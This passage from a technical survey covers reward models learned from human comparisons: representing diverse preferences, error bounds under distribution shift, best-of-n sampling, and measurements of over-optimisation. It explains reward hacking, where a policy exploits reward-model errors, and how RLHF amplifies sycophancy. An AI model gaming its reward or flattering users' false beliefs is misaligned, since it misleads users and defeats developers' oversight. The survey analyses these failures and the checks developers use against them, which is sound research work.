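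The definitions do not imply the trilemma either. A policy counts as representative if its estimated average value across the population is within ε of the true average. If people could rate a policy from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,000 would achieve ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population was a million or eight billion. That is far fewer than the 10 to 100 million samples the paper asserts are needed for global representation. A policy counts as robust if it stays above some minimum value under most disturbances, so every policy is robust if the minimum is low enough. An impossibility theorem would need stricter definitions and an argument that they conflict.

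The proven obstacle to representing a population is that comparisons can fail to reveal average rewards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found. More computing power would not remove this obstacle, but asking a different kind of question might. The tensions that Sahoo and colleagues describe may well be real too, since a homogeneous group of annotators gives more consistent labels but a narrower view of what people want.

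### Rewards for groups and individuals

If one reward can't describe everyone, a learner can fit several, but it first has to find out whose preferences differ, and anonymous labels are not enough for that. If responses A and B each win half the time, everyone may be indifferent, or half the people may strongly prefer A and the other half B. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot separate these cases, but two per person identify the mix of preference types under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can have a similar effect. These results assume unlimited data of this kind, so they don't show how many labels a learner needs in practice.

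The earlier √(d/n) rate for linear rewards gives a rough idea of how many labels separate rewards require. Suppose a reward with 4,096 features takes 100,000 labels to learn to some accuracy. Learning separate rewards to the same accuracy then takes a million labels for ten known groups and 100 million for 1,000 individuals. If a small group makes up 1% of annotators, getting 100,000 labels from it through random recruitment means collecting 10 million in total, so recruiting its members directly requires far fewer labels.

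Learning a separate reward for each person becomes practical if people differ in only a few ways. Many methods assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared components. With five components, each person needs about 122 labels, or 5/4,096 of the original 100,000, once the learner knows the components. For 1,000 people, that adds 122,000 labels. If someone's values can't be expressed as a weighted sum of these components, the learner will get their reward wrong however many labels they give.

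Another option, which needs no extra labels, is to detect disagreement without resolving it. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that returns a distribution of scores for each response. They trained it on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without indicating which standard applied to each pair. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. However, this method favours responses that nobody objects to, which is itself a value judgement.

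A developer with several rewards still has to decide what the model should do. The developer can combine the rewards into one policy, for instance with a welfare floor, or match each user with a suitable reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that matching may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold.

The model can also show several answers and let people choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) specifies that the von Neumann winner's guarantee covers only opponents that give a single output. In the opening example, a model that let Ann, Ben and Cal each choose a favourite from all three answers would have a win rate of five in six against the von Neumann winner, counting ties as half a win.

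## When a learned reward model can be trusted

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. They set aside some labelled pairs before training and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Label noise limits this accuracy. If people pick the better response 84% of the time, even the true reward function would match only 84% of their labels.

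High accuracy on this test is weak evidence about the trained policy. The held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, but reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highly, and the test may not include any of these. If one response in 10,000 is of a particular kind, a test of 1,000 pairs (2,000 responses) has an 82% chance of containing none.

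### From the data to the new policy

Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error at output y. Suppose the new policy π makes no output more than C times as likely as the data did. Then

average of e under π = Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ Σ C · π_data(y) e(y) = C × average of e on the data.

With an average error of 0.01 on the data and C = 10, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.1. With C = 1,000 the limit is 10, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. (Comparisons leave the level of the scores open, so e measures the error after shifting the scores for each prompt to fit the true rewards.)

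A policy that maximises the learned reward can be worse than the best policy because the reward model overrates the policy's own outputs or underrates those of the best policy. Its suboptimality gap is therefore at most the sum of the reward model's average errors under the two policies. The gap reaches this bound when the errors are exactly on the outputs that the policy has made more likely, and training moves the policy towards this case because overrated outputs have high scores.

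For root-mean-square errors, the earlier bound √C(π) · ε is often smaller, since C(π) is an average ratio, not the largest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no way of using the reward model avoids this dependence on C(π). For every method and every coverage level C* from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a problem on which the method earns at least ¼√C* · ε less than some policy with C(π) ≤ C*. With ε = 0.01 and C* = 1,600, the method earns at least 0.1 less. The theorem covers methods that use only the reference policy and the reward model, so new labels could still help.

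### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The reference policy writes n responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A response can be chosen only if it appears among the n, which happens with probability at most n times its reference probability, so C is at most n for any reward model. If no two responses have the same score, the average ratio C(π) is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For n = 1,000 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the average error is then at most about 0.22.

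Suppose the reference policy gives a good response, worth 1, 10% of the time. Another 0.1% of the time, it gives a worthless response that the reward model scores at 2. All other responses are worthless, and the reward model scores them at 0. This reward model misorders at most 0.2% of random pairs, and its average error is 0.002.

| n | Chance that the overrated response wins | True average reward |
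|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.65 |
| 44 | 4% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.007 |

At n = 10, the average error is 0.0199, just under the bound of 0.02. True reward peaks at n = 44 and eventually drops below that of the reference policy, while the average score keeps rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling can do about as well as any method if the largest ratio is bounded and n is well chosen, but over-optimises on some problems when n is too large. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell. They propose choosing among the n responses by randomly rejecting candidates in a way that imitates a chi-squared penalty. For a fixed penalty strength, this method's results do not get worse as n grows.

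### Low error with high regret

Policy optimisation has no built-in limit like n. If every output has probability at least m under the data distribution, no policy can have a ratio above 1/m, so an average error of ε guarantees a suboptimality gap of at most 2ε/m. But if m is one in a million, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 with this bound requires an average error of at most 0.00000005.

If the average error is instead fixed at about 0.001, the reward model can still score a worthless output above the best one, provided the worthless output makes up less than a thousandth of the data. A policy that maximises the score then always gives the worthless output. The four-output example, where one unlucky label misled maximum likelihood, was a small case of this. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a sufficiently low expected error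 guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret.

They also show that regularisation, such as a KL penalty, leaves similar problems. For example, suppose a bad output has reference probability one in a million and true reward 0, and all other outputs have true reward 1. If the reward model scores the bad output at 3 and the others correctly, its average error under the reference policy is three in a million. With a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised learned reward gives the bad output 99.8% of the time.

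Clipping the scores to the known range of rewards, from 0 to 1, would prevent this. In the example, the bad output's clipped score would tie with the others, so the output would stay as rare as before. By the earlier limit on how far the KL solution can raise a probability, C is at most e^(R′/β), where R′ is the range of the scores. With clipping, R′ = 1, so for β = 0.1 this bound is about 22,000. Even with C = 22,000, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 under the new policy requires an average error below about five in a million.

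### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where scores have no limit. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0.

Raising the total probability of a set of outputs from q under the reference policy to a much larger α requires a KL divergence of about α log(α/q). Suppose the chance of a score above x is x⁻³ under the reference policy, so that scores above 1,000 have probability 10⁻⁹. Raising this probability to 1% adds at least about 10 to the average score, with a divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 also adds at least about 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. A policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence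 by going further into the tail.

If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average. For a normally distributed true reward, a divergence of K raises the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.02 for K = 0.0003. The policy then has an enormous score but is no more useful than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. They note that training may find other kinds of high-scoring policies instead.

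Light tails help if the error is also independent of the true reward. The KL solution weights each output by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), so the error has no effect on how the policy reweights V, and a weaker penalty always raises the average true reward. (The tails must fall faster than any exponential. Otherwise the penalised objective becomes infinite once β is small enough.)

The evidence on real reward models is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Giving the highest-scoring one they found 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02.

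But light tails do not prevent over-optimisation when errors depend on quality. In an example from the same paper, true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses between −1 and 1 get a score with normal noise of variance 4, and all others get exactly the right score. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so selecting for them never pushes average quality above 1, although much better responses exist. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the normal noise favours the top of the middle group, which makes it 1.)

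### A penalty based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation r between the learned and true rewards on the reference policy's outputs. The two rewards can differ by any amount on outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages under that policy. The learned reward then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a noise term with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the average of this noise by at most √χ², where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, equal to C(π) − 1. Rearranging gives their theorem:

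gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

The theorem requires only that the errors have finite variance, so it also covers some heavy-tailed errors. The second policy in the x⁻³ example has a KL divergence of 0.0003 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

For best-of-n sampling, we can calculate every term. The next table gives all gains in standard deviations, assuming that r = 0.9 and that the learned scores are normally distributed.

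| n | Gain in learned reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Gain if both rewards are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | none | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | none | 2.92 |

The guarantee is best near n = 10 and disappears well before n = 100, because the theorem allows for errors that are largest on the highest-scoring outputs. If the errors are normally distributed noise, more samples keep helping. The correlation on the reference policy's outputs is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to determine which one applies.

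The theorem suggests subtracting a constant times √χ² from the learned reward during training. Laidlaw and colleagues ran an RLHF experiment in which a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a chi-squared penalty to 16.94, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. For each method, the team reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a developer could not observe the true reward.

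The form of the penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, each slightly low dose looks harmless, but repeated low doses lead to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in how often the patient reached each state improved on the reference policy there, while penalising changes in the actions did not. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one response. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

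### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses without noise. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against these models and scored the results with the gold model.

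The gold score first rose and then fell. The curves d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning fitted it well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and β is a fitted constant unrelated to the penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

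Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings.

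They did not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Their theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

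where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws lies about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 1, the limit is 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. The divergence worth allowing also grows with log M, so ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of it.

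In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. This is strong evidence for some kind of logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root. The theory also leaves out much of what makes reward models useful, because in it the labels on one response give no information about a similar response that nobody compared.

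Collecting new labels during training reduces over-optimisation but does not always eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training, using a 410-million-parameter policy and another gold reward model. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the reference policy was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

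### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still work poorly for training. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. Scaling up all the scores would raise the variance, but engineers usually normalise the scores, so the spread among likely responses matters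 relative to the overall scale of the scores.

The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models, again using a strong reward model as the ground truth. They also built a reward model that kept the true ranking but reduced the differences between scores.

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on responses in a public dataset |
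|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each kind | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on pairs from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones. The gain in true reward after one pass over the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly than either, at 0.94. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect. The faster gains were also only an early advantage, because in long runs the true reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. For best-of-n sampling, the variance is irrelevant,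 and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The third row is a reason for caution about public benchmarks, which test reward models on responses from sources other than the policy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause reward hacking. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares eight strong reward models with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. The policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

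### How a small bias becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Accuracy on held-out labels does not reveal sycophancy if the labellers tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, because a reward model that has learned this bias matches their labels better than one that has not.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation magnifies such a bias. Optimising a reward r under a KL penalty of weight β changes the probability of an agreeing answer by exactly Cov(a, e^(ηr)) / E[e^(ηr)], where η = 1/β, a is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and the covariance and average are over the reference policy's answers. For small η, the change is about η · p(1 − p) · Δ, where p is the initial probability of agreeing and Δ is the average score of agreeing answers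 minus that of correcting answers.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equal, the fitted reward is higher for agreement by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The best penalised policy then agrees 23% of the time at η = 1, 65% at η = 10 and 93% at η = 20. If the reference policy agrees only 0.1% of the time, the same bias raises the rate to 0.7% at η = 10.

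The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not determine the direction of the effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Δ is the average log-odds in favour of the agreeing answer. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on 90% of the pairs, but only 1% of the time on the other 10%. It wins most comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the reward favours correction on average. When η is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also outweigh the averages.

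Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic on these prompts as n grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

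The paper also derives the correction that keeps sycophancy from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, subtracting 0.2 brings the rate back to 20%. This requires a detector for such agreement that works during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper did not test the correction in training.

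### Checks a developer can make

The most direct check is to have people compare the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's on new prompts. A thousand labels give the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, without assuming anything about the reward model. The test measures an average preference for these labellers, these prompts and this version of the policy, so further training makes the result out of date. If a developer uses 1,000 labels each to pick the best of 20 equally good versions, the winner will look about 3 points better than it is, so the winner needs a second test with new labels.

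An average can also hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success rose under optimisation while one kind of failure grew, so a check for falling true reward would have missed it. Each kind of failure therefore needs to be counted separately. Even if none of 1,000 responses shows a given failure, its rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Comparing against the labels cannot detect a bias that the labellers share.

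Measuring disagreement among several reward models takes fewer resources and no new labels. A developer can train the models with different random seeds or on different parts of the data and use the lowest score for each response. If each of five reward models has an independent 10% chance of overrating a response, all five will overrate it only once in 100,000 times. But if the error comes from the labels or from the language model they all started from, the chance that all five overrate it stays near 10%. High disagreement is therefore good evidence that a score is unreliable, but agreement is only weak evidence that it is reliable. Wolf and colleagues tried both the average and the lowest score across reward models from successive rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

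Another test is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward model. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that reward functions learned alongside one policy can fail when reused for a new one. Such a failure shows that the reward model depended on the path the first policy took. Even if the new policy succeeds, the test has checked the reward model only on the outputs that policy happened to find.

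Limits on the shift from the data give a different kind of guarantee, because they limit the effect of any error in the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, C ≤ n always holds, so developers don't need to measure C to know this limit. With exact KL-penalised training and clipped scores, C is at most e^(R′/β). To turn either limit into a bound on the error under the new policy, the developer must also know the error on the data. Developers can't measure that error directly because nobody observes true rewards, but they can estimate it from repeated labels on the same pairs if the labels are sound.

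Measuring the shift after training is less reliable. Suppose a policy matches the reference policy except that it gives one bad response once in a thousand times instead of once in a billion. Its KL divergence is about 0.01, but its average ratio C(π) is about 1,000. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing the bad one.

Stopping training early also limits the shift. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward in MDPs, but may miss gains from further training.

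Before training starts, a developer can also use the reward model to score a sample of the policy's responses and check whether the scores differ enough to learn from. Another test, which Shapira and colleagues used, is to score matched sets of answers that either agree with the user or correct them. This test works for any flaw that someone can describe and produce on purpose, such as padding or false confidence, but it cannot find flaws that nobody has thought of.
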